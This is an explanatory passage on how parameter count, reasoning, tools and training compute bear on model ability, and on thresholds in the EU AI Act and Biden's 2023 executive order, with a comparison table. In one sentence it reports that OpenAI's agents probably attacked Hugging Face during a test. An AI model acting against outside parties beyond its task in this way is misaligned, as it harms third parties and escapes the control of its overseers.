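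The same model can give different answers when it reasons first. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 17.3 points higher on Li's questions when it reasoned before answering. The average gain across 30 comparisons of this kind was 2.3 points, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 11 points lower. Hägele and colleagues also found that errors tend to be more scattered when reasoning is longer.

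Tools change what a model can do and what its mistakes can cause. A model with a search engine can look up facts it never stored, so a small model with search may answer more factual questions than a large one without it. A model with access to a computer can act on a mistaken idea instead of only stating it. In July 2026, OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, but no public evidence shows that the models' size caused this unexpected behavior.

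### Parameter and compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers have nevertheless used parameter count to help decide which models to regulate. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Under Recital 98, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, a model is considered to show significant generality if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale. Next-token prediction is a form of self-supervision because the text itself supplies the right answers.

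The EU AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII. Parameter count is listed first, and the other criteria include training data, training compute, kinds of input and output, test results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. The Commission can therefore consider many of the differences that parameter count leaves out.

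In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines that use training compute instead of the recital's billion parameters. They generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose this figure because it is roughly the compute needed to train a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. By the formula C = 6ND, such a model would reach 10²³ FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

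In the United States, President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required a dual-use foundation model to have "at least tens of billions of parameters", broad training data, and high performance, or the potential for it, on tasks that pose serious security risks. The order's interim reporting rule instead used a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

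These thresholds can classify the same language model differently. The table below covers only the numerical part of each test. All the models except the first are hypothetical.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | At least 1 billion parameters | Tens of billions of parameters | More than 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters, 0.3 trillion tokens | 3.1 × 10²³ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
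| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10²³ | Yes | No | Yes |
| 1 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²¹ | Yes | No | No |
| 0.5 billion parameters, 40 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²³ | No | No | Yes |

The case for using parameter count is mainly practical. A developer chooses it before training, so a company can tell in advance whether a rule will apply. Anyone with the weights can check it without testing the model. Ability tests can only be run after training, and their results depend on how the questions are worded and how hard the testers try. A size threshold also exempts most small developers, because they can't afford to train very large models.

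One objection is that a threshold based on parameter count ignores training data. The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of 2.02 for the 8-billion-parameter model in the table, almost the same as the 2.01 it predicts for a model with GPT-3's size and amount of training text. Yet only the larger model would meet a threshold of tens of billions of parameters. A developer could stay below such a threshold by training a smaller model on more text.

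The threshold may also be ambiguous, because Recital 98 and Annex XIII don't specify whether to count total or active parameters. A mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion total and 3 billion active parameters would meet a threshold of 10 billion only if the total is used. And if smaller models keep improving at the rate the densing law describes, any fixed number will soon become outdated.

Developers of closed models seldom publish their parameter counts, which makes the figures hard for outsiders to check. Li estimates the size of these models from how many obscure facts they know. He estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% prediction interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Some of his estimates are much too low because the models refused to answer questions. EU regulators have better access, since the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document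 the parameter count and generally lets the Commission's AI Office request that documentation.

Training compute avoids some of these problems because it depends on both data and active parameters. By the formula C = 6ND, Mistral Large 4 would pass 10²⁵ FLOP after about 32 trillion tokens. A model that used all 1.05 trillion parameters on every token would pass it after 1.6 trillion tokens. news.at found nothing in the company's documents about whether Mistral Large 4 falls under the EU's rules for systemic risk.

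But training compute can also be hard for outsiders to check, and a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as training methods improve. Training compute also doesn't include the computation a model uses for reasoning after its release, or reflect the tools that users connect to it. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a company that modifies another's model as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, although fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour with far less.
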